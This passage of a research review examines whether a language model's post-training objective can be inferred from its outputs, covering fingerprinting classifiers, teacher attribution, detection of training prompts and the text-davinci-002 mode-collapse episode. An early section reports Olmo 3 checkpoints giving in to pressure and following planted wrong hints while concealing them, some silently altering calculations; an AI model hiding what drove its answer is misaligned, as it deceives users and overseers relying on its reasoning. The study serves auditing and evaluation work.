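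The rate at which a model gives in to pressure changes earlier in training than the set of questions on which it gives in. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict the released model's pattern across questions, after accounting for answers that changed without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with similar average rates can therefore give in on quite different questions. Because the data and objective changed together, these checkpoints can't show which one produced the pattern.

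### Following hints and hiding them

A model can also defer to a hint without admitting it. In a case study of Olmo 3, Dhoot placed a wrong answer in a block of metadata above each question, as if it came from an answer key. The test used 100 questions that the base model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, and sampled 20 answers per question from each checkpoint.

The base model gave the answer planted in the hint about 10% of the time. That rate nearly doubled after SFT, fell slightly after DPO and fell further after RLVR. An AI judge also checked whether the written reasoning disclosed the hint. Among answers that followed the hint, the share whose reasoning did not disclose its influence was lowest after SFT, at 43%. It rose to more than half after DPO and changed little after RLVR. The base model had the highest share, but mostly because its reasoning was repetitive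 or missing.

The SFT model often worked out the right answer, pointed out that it conflicted with the metadata, and then gave the planted answer anyway. In 42% of the DPO cases, the model silently changed a number or a step so that its calculation led to the planted answer.

The share of hint-following answers that conceal the hint can rise even if the model doesn't conceal more often. If 19 of 100 answers follow the hint and 8 of those conceal it, the share is 42%. If training then makes three of the open cases resist the hint, the share rises to 8 of 16, or 50%. The altered calculations suggest that DPO also changed how the model reasoned, but the study covers one model family, and each stage changed both the data and the objective. A smaller test on 60 difficult science questions from GPQA showed a similar pattern with more uncertainty.

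## What traces of training have been recovered from outputs?

Outsiders usually have access only to the released model, and often only to the text it produces. Researchers have used outputs, sometimes with token probabilities, to determine which model wrote a text, which teacher model wrote a model's training answers, and which prompts a model saw during reinforcement learning. None of the methods below identifies the training objective.

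### Which model wrote the text

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 mostly open-ended prompts from eight models, each from a different family, such as Llama, Qwen, Claude and GPT. They described each answer by its layout, length, grammar, vocabulary, short runs of words and characters, and embedding. They then used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these features for each model, to pick the most likely source. They tested it only on prompts that they had not used to fit the weights. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

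| Text the classifier received | Layout and length only | Words and characters only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 52% | 80% | 81% |
| Without opening and closing words, formatting, capitals or punctuation | 26% | 68% | 67% |
| Paraphrased in full by a language model | 48% | 68% | 72% |
| Both changes | 23% | 54% | 56% |

The classifier was still right more than half the time after both changes, so it evidently uses more than headings and bullet points. It did much worse when the task left little freedom in what to write. On one set of prompts, accuracy was between 85% and 95% for explanations, arguments and creative writing, but only 36% for rewriting a given text and 39% for combining several sources. Accuracy also fell with less text, to between 22% and 27% for 50 words from an answer after both changes. A classifier fitted on English answers was right about 35%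 of the time on Persian ones. The classifier also always picks one of the eight candidate models, even if another model wrote the text.

Related models are harder to tell apart. For six pairs of Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%, where chance is 50%. For three pairs of a teacher and a student model distilled from it, accuracy was 75%, 78% and 99.6%. Modarres and colleagues conclude that distillation can leave a strong signature of its own. However, each student was also smaller than its teacher, and they didn't compare the students with undistilled models of the same size.

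They also fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and then scaled those weights to between 5% and 100% of full strength. The adapted model became easier to tell from the original as the strength increased. Neighboring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the accuracy stayed close to chance. Light further training may therefore change a model too little to detect, even when the original is available for comparison.

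### Models that differ only by chance

Models from different families differ in almost everything, so a classifier's high accuracy in telling them apart doesn't show which differences it detects. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) removed the differences one at a time. The models continued the first 50 characters of web pages, and a small neural network learned to identify which model wrote each text.

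| What differed between the models | Number of models | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, including the pretraining data | 6 | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Size, with the same data | 3 | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate | 3 | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Random seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order | 3 | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Initial weights only | 3 | 39.9% | 33.3% |
| Order of the SFT data only | 3 | 40.3% | 33.3% |

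For the last row, Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model with the same loss and the same examples, changing only the order of the examples. The 40.3% accuracy is for identifying the copy from a single text. If the errors were independent and split evenly between the other two copies, choosing the most common guess across 500 texts from one copy would identify it correctly more than 99% of the time.

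Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO, and a classifier tells their outputs apart 90% of the time. This doesn't show that the classifier found anything specific to DPO, because two SFT copies would also be distinguishable. The relevant baseline is the classifier's accuracy on two runs with the same objective, not chance. Even if the classifier beats that baseline, the data or the learning rate could have caused the difference. A convincing test would train several models with each objective, on several datasets, and check whether the classifier can identify the objective for runs and datasets it has never seen.

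Two of the study's findings make the problem somewhat less severe. When pretraining on the same data continued to a trillion tokens, models with different data orders or initial weights became harder to tell apart, though developers rarely hold everything else fixed for that long, and SFT runs are short. The differences also seem shallow, since a classifier that used only word frequencies did almost as well on the last row, at 39.9%.

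These classifiers also judge one text at a time, so they can't detect a loss of variety, which shows only across repeated answers.

### Which teacher wrote the training answers

With access to token probabilities, an auditor can test whether a model has become better at predicting a particular teacher's text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student $S$ with an earlier checkpoint $R$ from the same model line. They ask each candidate teacher to answer the same prompts and score every answer $y$ by

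$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{\pi_R(y \mid x)}$$

This is the log ratio $h_\theta$ from the DPO loss, with $R$ as the reference model, divided by the answer's length. In the simplest version of the method, the candidate with the highest average score is the likely teacher.

Dividing by the reference's probability matters because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the student's average loss per token is 0.6 on teacher A's answers and 0.8 on teacher B's, while the reference, an earlier checkpoint, had losses of 0.7 and 1.1. The student predicts A's text better, but it has improved more on B's (by 0.3, compared with 0.1 on A's), so the method identifies B as the teacher.

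Rawat and colleagues used SFT to train 24 small student models on mathematical answers from three teachers and kept the 19 whose test scores improved. Their method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19, while using the student's probability alone identified it for two. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models whose developers had trained them on R1's answers. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers applied two decision rules and reported the more accurate one.

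The method fails under several conditions:

- **Hidden reasoning.** When the researchers scored only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, the method never named R1. Many commercial reasoning models show only a summary of their reasoning.
- **A poor reference.** For instruction-tuned Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, using a base model as the reference lowered accuracy from 100% to zero.
- **Unusual instructions.** When the teacher had answered in a special format, the method was right for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers some of the student's own answers raised this to three.
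- **No teacher among the candidates.** Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher requires a threshold. With one set on other students, the method detected 13 of 19 cases and made no false accusations, but it detected only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, it falsely accused another model in 5 of 19 cases.

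Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to models with undisclosed training data. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with its preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, which fits the dates because R1 came out between the preview and the final model. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but the only OpenAI reference outside that family was GPT-2 XL, which is far too old to be reliable. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

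They also found that o1 and its successor o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. To test for this, they scored each o1 answer twice, once as written and once with every non-ASCII character replaced by a code. If the student learned from o1, the replacement should raise its loss more than it raises the reference model's. The difference between the two increases was 0.057 to 0.073 in four students trained on o1's answers, and −0.073 to 0.037 in nine models with no expected link to o1.

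The gap was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B, more than ten times as large as in the known students. Gaps this large cast doubt on the test as well as on the models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap dropped to 0.32 when the reference was the smaller GPT-OSS model instead of GPT-2 XL. Old reference models may handle unusual characters badly, and none of the nine control models had such a distant reference.

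### Naming the teacher from text alone

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, need neither token probabilities nor an earlier checkpoint. Their method, SCOUT, compares habits of grammar:

1. It replaces each word in the first 2,000 characters of an answer with its part of speech and counts runs of three to five tags. The opening "Alright, so I have", which is typical of DeepSeek-R1, becomes one such run.
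2. It averages the counts over all of a candidate's answers to form a profile, and drops the 15% of patterns that differ least between candidates.
3. It measures the distance $\delta_i(S, T_k)$ between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the profile of candidate $T_k$.
4. It compares this distance with those of the other candidates:

$$Z(S, T_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S, T_k) - \mu_i(T_k)}{\sigma(T_k)}$$

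Here $\mu_i(T_k)$ is the other candidates' average distance from $T_k$ on that prompt, and $\sigma(T_k)$ is the spread of their distances over all prompts. The $T_k$ with the lowest $Z$ is the likely teacher. Suppose a student is at a distance of 0.40 from A and 0.50 from B. If the other candidates average 0.45 from A and 0.70 from B, with a spread of 0.10 in both cases, the scores are −0.5 and −2. SCOUT selects B because the student is much closer to B than the other candidates are on average, but only slightly closer to A.

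Immediately after SFT, SCOUT detected the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversations. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT did not wrongly identify another model. They then tested 12 public models that other groups had built by further training two R1-distilled models. Ten of the 12 had received reward-based or self-play training without any new R1 text. SCOUT identified R1 as a teacher of all 12 on each of four prompt sets, and correctly did not identify it for the two pre-distillation models.

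When Rawat and colleagues' method used the checkpoint from before distillation as its reference, it also identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 models on mathematics, but for none on one conversation set and four on the other. When it used the distilled checkpoint instead, it identified R1 for three models on each mathematics set, because the comparison then covered only the training after distillation.

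Language models that read the mathematics answers and guessed the teacher were right for 11 or 12 of the 12 models, so SCOUT's result there is less impressive than it seems. SCOUT's advantage is on conversation, where those judges were right for at most one model, but it depends on the filter in step 2. On one conversation set, SCOUT identified R1 for only one of the 12 when the filter dropped either none or 25% of the patterns. All 12 also have the same teacher, and the two early checkpoints were the only models in this test without R1 training. The test therefore doesn't measure how often SCOUT would wrongly identify R1 as the teacher of a reasoning model with a similar style. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the candidates also sharply lowered accuracy.

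### What later training erases

Jang and colleagues followed 13 public training pipelines from before distillation to the last available checkpoint. In every pipeline, the student moved closer to its teacher's profile, relative to the other candidates, during distillation, and was still closer than at the start after every later stage, including preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Later training didn't consistently strengthen or weaken the trace. Of the 12 descendants of the R1-distilled models, seven showed a stronger trace than their immediate parents on one mathematics set, and three did on the other.

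SFT on another teacher's answers quickly erased the trace. Jang and colleagues trained students on a second round of 800 answers from a new teacher. After 5% of the round, or 40 answers, SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of 36 cases. After 25%, it did so in all 36. In a separate test with 18 students, they removed the new teacher from the candidates to see whether SCOUT would identify the first one instead. It did so for all 18 students after 2% of the second round, but for only six at the end, the number expected from random guessing.

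The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning probably comes from who writes the training answers. During reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text, which already has the first teacher's style, while the second round of SFT supplies text in a different style. The experiment doesn't include SFT on the model's own answers, which would show whether the objective also matters. If an auditor finds no trace of an earlier teacher, that is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because a developer could hide the traces by training the model on a few hundred answers from another teacher.

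### Which prompts the model trained on

The usual tests for training data look for text with unusually high probability. They work poorly for RLVR, which has no example answers to memorise. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead look for prompts whose answers have narrowed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and counted symbolic three-word sequences, such as steps in an equation, that recurred in at least half of the answers to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the total rose from 856 to 4,673 for training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. Answers to both kinds of prompt became more alike, but answers to training prompts narrowed more.

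Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, needs only text. It samples 32 answers to a prompt and computes the edit distance between every pair, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Counting by characters, "2x + 3" and "2x + 5" have a distance of 1/6. For each answer, the detector keeps the distance to its nearest neighbor. It then averages the $k$ smallest of these values:

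$$\text{Min-}k\text{NN}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} d_{(t)}$$

where $d_{(1)} \le d_{(2)} \le \dots$ are the sorted nearest-neighbor distances and $k$ is normally 10. A low score suggests that the prompt was in the training data. Using nearest neighbors instead of all pairs allows for models that settle on several solutions, since each answer needs only one close match.

Across eight RLVR models, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. AUROC is the chance that a random training prompt scores lower than a random unseen one. An AUROC of 0.70 is too low to identify individual training prompts reliably. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen prompts would correctly flag only about 18% of training prompts.

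Problem difficulty may explain part of the result. The unseen prompts for the four public models came mainly from hard competitions, and answers to harder problems may vary more whether or not the model has seen them. For the other four models, Zhang and colleagues controlled which puzzles entered training. The average there was slightly lower, at 0.68, and one model scored only 0.57. Still, the nearly equal counts at step 50 suggest that much of the difference arises during training.

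Rewording the prompts hardly affected the detector, but lower sampling temperatures weakened it. For a model trained on both mathematics and code, the detector scored 0.80 on mathematics and 0.69 on code, where solutions vary more. It also worked less well when the problems were probably in the model's pretraining data.

A low score doesn't identify the training algorithm. The detector worked on models trained with PPO, GRPO and DAPO, even though DAPO includes a change meant to encourage exploration. It also reached 0.76 on the distillation prompts of OpenR1-Distill-7B, which was trained to imitate a reasoning model's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student inherited its teacher's narrowing. Alternatively, SFT itself may make answers to its training prompts more alike, as the theory of SFT predicts when a dataset has only a few answers per prompt. Either way, an SFT model produces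 the same signal as an RLVR model.

### Does any of these methods name the objective?

| Method | Access | What it recovers | Why it doesn't name the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modarres and colleagues | Text | The model | The models also differ in data, size and developer |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Text | The individual training run | Runs with the same objective are distinguishable |
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint | The teacher | Every student with a known teacher had learned from it by SFT |
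| Jang and colleagues | Text | The teacher | The trace remains after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeated answers | The training prompts | Several RL algorithms and imitation produce the same signal |

Token probabilities can distinguish objectives more directly when the models share training data and a starting checkpoint. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, for example, the GRPO model's confidence on trivia questions jumped, while the SFT model's rose gradually. But the jump is a trace of the pass/fail reward, not of reinforcement learning in general, since a reward for accurate confidence would also favor a gradual rise.

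Researchers with access to the weights can also make comparisons inside the network. Blank and colleagues, for example, compared activations in Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints. But they already knew which objective had produced each checkpoint, and the difference they measured reflects the preference data as well as the DPO loss.

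## Can an outsider identify the objective from behaviour alone?

In 2022, many close followers of language models wrongly assumed that OpenAI had trained one of its models with RLHF. At least one researcher believed this partly because the model's outputs were narrow.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described odd behavior in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model offered to developers. The title originally ended with "due to RLHF". The model gave nearly the same answer every time it was asked "are bugs real?", assigning many tokens a probability above 99%. It strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

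OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, where janus publicized the correction, cite OpenAI's model index. The index lists the training method as SFT on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, gives the same account and adds that the next model, text-davinci-003, was trained using RLHF with PPO.

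OpenAI's documentation had made the mistake easy. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained how RLHF had produced the InstructGPT models and announced that these were now the default for developers. Only a footnote disclosed that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method". A later post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, calls this a lie, while one reply argues that OpenAI never explicitly said the models were the same. A commenter there dates OpenAI's model index to October 2022, so the right answer was probably public when janus posted in November.

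The model's behavior also seemed to confirm the mistake. janus reasoned that a model trained to predict text does worse when its confidence is unjustified, while reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy. That argument works for pretraining on varied text but fails for SFT on top-rated outputs, which can have nearly the same target as reinforcement learning, because a model that imitates a narrow set of answers should be confident in them. janus had good reason to think that RLHF could produce this behavior, but no evidence that SFT rarely does.

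The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as an indirect cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI told one commenter that the rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT on their outputs could have passed on their narrowness. OpenAI didn't say how it had trained those models.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003 and found no collapse onto the number 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the trained models'. The post concludes that outputs from RLHF models probably did not narrow text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 came out later, so it probably didn't write any of text-davinci-002's training answers.

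A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both built on code-davinci-002, not davinci, so comparing them with davinci had mixed the effect of post-training with the effect of a different base model. Another commenter, who used the models to write poetry, found text-davinci-003 the most repetitive, the opposite of what the number test suggested. Token entropy could miss this kind of repetition, because stories can differ at every word and still all end in a wedding party.

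One of janus's examples also appeared in davinci, which had no post-training. In a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave early. The follow-up lists ten davinci completions of the same opening at a temperature of 0.3, and someone leaves in six of them.

### How much a signature can prove

A behavioral signature is evidence for an objective only if it is more likely under that objective than under the alternatives. For a signature $s$ and a choice between DPO and SFT, Bayes' rule gives

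$$\frac{P(\text{DPO} \mid s)}{P(\text{SFT} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{DPO})}{P(\text{SFT})} \cdot \frac{P(s \mid \text{DPO})}{P(s \mid \text{SFT})}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of DPO models have low diversity, and so do 80% of SFT models that learned from a single teacher. The ratio for low diversity is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. An auditor who starts with even odds and observes low diversity should put the probability of DPO at only 53%. High diversity would be more informative. Observing it would lower the probability of DPO to 33%, because it appears in 10% of the DPO models and 20% of the SFT models. Someone who always guessed DPO for low diversity and SFT for high diversity would be right 55% of the time.

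The ratio also depends on which SFT models the auditor considers. If only 20% of SFT models trained on varied human answers have low diversity, the ratio for that group is 4.5, and the probability of DPO rises to 82%. If half of all SFT models learned from one teacher and half from varied human answers, 50% of all SFT models would have low diversity, and the probability of DPO would be 64%. The auditor therefore needs to know how common each kind of training data is, which developers often don't disclose.

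Knowledge of industry practice can be better evidence of a model's training objective than the model's behaviour. If an auditor believes that 90% of comparable models were trained with DPO, observing low diversity in a model's outputs raises the probability that it was trained with DPO from 90% to only 91%.

Combining signatures helps if they provide separate information. Suppose DPO and SFT models are equally common, and two signatures each appear in 60% of DPO models and 40% of SFT models. Finding one signature gives a 60% probability of DPO. If the signatures are independent within each group, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, and finding both gives 69%. But if 90% of DPO models and 85% of SFT models with the first signature also have the second, the combined ratio is only 1.59 and finding both gives 61%, so testing for the second adds almost nothing.

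Many of the usual measures overlap. For example, a model that concentrates its probability on one answer will have both low diversity and high confidence. A single teacher model could also pass on both narrow answers and a habit of giving in to objections, so measures of the two would be correlated even though the behaviors are quite different.

### Candidate signatures

| Signature | What can produce it | Access needed | Main confound |
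|---|---|---|---|
| Low semantic diversity | SFT, DPO, RLHF; RLVR among correct answers | Repeated answers to each prompt | A narrow teacher |
| Low wording diversity | RLHF, SFT on uniform text | Repeated answers to each prompt | Answer length and temperature |
| Low token entropy | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Token probabilities | Freedom of wording, which varies with the task and prompt |
| A pass@k curve that rises little with k | RLVR, many passes of SFT | Many answers to checkable problems | Problems the model already solves at the first attempt |
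| Overconfidence | DPO, RL with pass/fail rewards, SFT on unrepresentative data | An answer key, and token probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence | The chat template |
| Giving in to objections | SFT, DPO, RLHF, instruction data in pretraining | Conversations of several turns | The teachers' traits and the wording of the objection |

Every row lists more than one possible cause. Some signatures can also move in opposite directions under the same objective. For example, DPO raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 but lowered it in Tülu 3, and word-level variety in Olmo 3's stories rose while variety of meaning fell. nostalgebraist's sycophancy test also didn't distinguish text-davinci-002 from text-davinci-003.

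### Distillation and mixed pipelines

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up traits that came from the other model's objective. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a common practice in which developers train a large model with reinforcement learning, then use its correct reasoning for SFT on smaller models. Sometimes they also use that reasoning to retrain the original starting checkpoint with SFT before another round of reinforcement learning. An auditor could therefore correctly detect traces of reinforcement learning in a model and still be wrong about how that model was trained.

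A distilled model doesn't necessarily copy its teacher in every situation, though. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) points out that it might revert to its earlier behaviour on new prompts. The paper investigates this by running each of the distilled model's responses through that model, its teacher and the student before distillation. This requires access to all three models, which an outsider rarely has.

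Traces of the original model can also survive further training. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports a negative result from using SFT followed by DPO to remove models' fingerprints and make their text harder to distinguish from human writing. A classifier meant to detect DPO could therefore learn to recognize the model families that had DPO in its training data, rather than DPO itself.

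Most modern models have no single post-training objective to identify, because developers typically combine SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data. Even if a developer uses each method at most once, there are 15 possible sequences, and repeating stages adds more. An auditor would have to decide whether to look for the last objective, the one with the largest effect or every objective used, because the answers could differ for the same model.

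An outsider also can't easily tell what a training stage changed without the checkpoint from before it. With only the final model, they can measure its entropy, but not how far entropy fell or at which stage. Access to the weights doesn't always solve this. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the size of the model's output layer stayed almost the same through SFT and GRPO.

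### System prompts, sampling and hidden probabilities

Commercial chatbots usually have hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and different instructions can make the same weights look narrow or varied. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers became more evenly spread than davinci's, though the effect was much weaker when the code appeared inside a chat. A few examples in the prompt could also prevent collapse. One commenter on the follow-up suggested that the system prompt might explain some of ChatGPT's narrowness. Developers can change these instructions overnight, as OpenAI did during the GPT-4o episode, so a signature can appear or disappear without any training.

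Lowering the sampling temperature can change a model's output probabilities in exactly the same way as training. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the most likely answer from 0.5 to 0.66. Training on ratings that favor familiar text produces the same three probabilities when that bias is as strong as the KL penalty ($\alpha = \beta$). If the provider hides the temperature, an outsider could not tell the two apart, however many samples they drew from this prompt.

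*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the hardware and software used to run a model leave small but detectable numerical traces in the text it generates. A classifier trained on SFT models from one provider and DPO models from another might therefore detect the difference between the providers rather than the difference between the objectives.

Token probabilities would help with some of these problems, but providers often limit access to them. Even in the text-davinci tests, OpenAI's interface didn't return probabilities for all tokens, so the follow-up could only give a range for the entropy. Outsiders can estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly, but rare answers remain hard to measure. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears on average once in 1,000 samples, but about 37% of sets of that size won't include it.

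Research on tracing a model's origin has found the same disadvantage. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that methods that use only a model's outputs are less reliable than those that use its internals, partly because outputs vary from sample to sample.

### Many objectives fit the same behavior

Even perfect knowledge of a model's output distribution wouldn't identify its objective, because many rewards can explain the same behavior. This is the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behavior. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Ng and Russell (2000).

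The tilted optimum makes the problem easy to see. Take any model $\pi$ and any reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that gives some probability to every answer. Define the reward as

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With this reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the observed model is exactly the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It is also the optimum for SFT on data with the same distribution. For example, a model that recommends a museum 80% of the time and baking 20% of the time could have come from any of these:

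| Training method | Reference model | Data or reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 80% of the example answers recommend a museum |
| RL with β = 0.1 | 50/50 | The museum scores 0.14 higher |
| RL with β = 1 | 50/50 | The museum scores 1.39 higher |
| RL with any β | 80/20 | Both answers score the same |
| DPO with β = 0.1 | 50/50 | Labellers prefer the museum 53% of the time |

An auditor who had the reference model could rule out some rows, but SFT would still fit.

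This argument allows any reward and assumes that training reaches its optimum. Real rewards are more limited. For example, if the relative odds of different right answers changed, that would be evidence against a pass/fail reward with an effective KL penalty, unless drift during training had caused the change. Imperfect training might leave other traces that differ between objectives, but only experiments can show whether these traces are consistent enough to identify the objective.

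Bou and colleagues try to narrow down the possible rewards instead of picking one. They used PPO to make small models less toxic, with scores from a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired each trained model's text $o^+$ with the original model's text $o^-$ for the same prompt. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of text features $\phi$, and that the trained model's text is the preferred one with probability

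$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big)$$

where $\theta$ contains the unknown weights and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Instead of a single estimate, the method gives a probability distribution over $\theta$, which becomes narrower as more pairs come in. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model with the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true one.

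This is useful evidence about what training encouraged, but it doesn't identify how the training worked. The formula treats any consistent difference between two models as a preference, so it would also return a reward for a model trained only with SFT. The retraining test can't identify the training method either, because two different rewards that produce the same behavior would both pass. The formula also requires text from the original model, which outsiders may not have.

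### Classifiers for training settings

No published classifier appears to identify a language model's post-training objective from its outputs. The closest work concerns image generators and image classifiers.

In *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network*, Guo, Asnani and colleagues (2023) predicted 37 training and design settings from generated images. Ten of these settings were loss functions, so predicting them comes close to naming the objective. The collection contained 1,000 images from each of 140 generators, and the researchers tested their classifier on generators it had not seen. On average, its predictions of whether a generator had used a given loss were 83.3% accurate, compared with 77.7% for a standard image network.

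The 83.3% is hard to interpret without a chance level. If only 20% of generators used a particular loss, a classifier that always output "no" would be right 80% of the time. The method is also designed to use links between settings, such as developers rarely combining two particular losses, so it could partly infer the loss from the generator's design. That is reasonable for investigating images, but it doesn't show that the loss has a detectable effect of its own.

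In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training the models themselves. They trained 10,000 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each with a random combination of 12 properties of its design, training algorithm and data. They then trained another network to predict these properties from a model's outputs on 100 images. The table shows its accuracy on models it hadn't seen, by how much of the output it received.

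| Output | Training algorithm (three options) | Portion of the data (seven options) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of every digit | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Ranking of the digits | 65.3% | 86.6% |
| Most likely digit only | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 14.3% |

The training algorithm was almost impossible to identify from the most likely digit alone. In the full outputs, the training data was easier to identify than the algorithm, even though there were more datasets to choose from. Text sampled repeatedly from a language model reveals more than its most likely output alone, because the variation between samples carries information about probabilities.

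Accuracy fell when the test models differed from the training models. Oh and colleagues trained the second network only on digit classifiers with two or three layers of each main type and tested it on classifiers with four. The network kept 77% of its advantage over chance on the other properties. When the test models used an unfamiliar algorithm and batch size, it kept 64%. These results are encouraging, but all the classifiers had the same task, and the three algorithms were different ways of minimizing a loss, not different objectives.

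### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could extend Oh and colleagues' approach to language models. One possible design has six steps:

1. Choose six small base models from different developers, preferably with little instruction data in their pretraining text.
2. Choose problems with checkable answers and collect solutions from four sources: people, one teacher model, many teacher models and the base model itself. Briefly fine-tune a copy of each base model on each source, so that every objective begins from the same 24 checkpoints.
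3. Train each checkpoint in five ways on the same problems: SFT on correct solutions from its source, DPO on correct and incorrect solutions, RLHF with a reward model fitted to those pairs, RLVR, and SFT on correct solutions that the model keeps generating during training.
4. Repeat every run with three random seeds and vary the learning rate and training length within each method. This gives 360 trained models.
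5. Collect outputs at several temperatures and with several system prompts, all on the same hardware. Test the classifier separately with text alone, with token probabilities, and with access to the starting checkpoint.
6. Train the classifier on five model families and three answer sources, then test it on the remaining family and source together. Repeat this for all 24 combinations.

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the classifier did much better when both the family and the answer source were new, that would suggest the objective leaves a trace that doesn't depend on either. If it succeeded only with familiar answer sources, it would have learned to recognize the data. The three seeds produce closely related models, so the margin of error should be calculated from differences between families and sources, not by treating all 360 models as independent.

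The classifier's mistakes would also be informative. If it distinguished ordinary SFT from RLVR but confused RLVR with SFT on the model's own fresh solutions, the behavioural differences it detects would come mainly from who writes the training answers rather than from the objective.

Success on these models wouldn't be enough to justify using the classifier to audit a commercial one. A second round would need models trained with several methods in varying orders, and the classifier would have to predict separately whether each method was used. It should also be able to abstain. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 could then be a final check, because their developers have published the training recipes and checkpoints.

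A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one. Oh and colleagues' accuracy was still rising when they had 5,000 models to learn from, each of which took only about five minutes to train. A classifier trained on a few hundred language models might fail only because it had too few examples.
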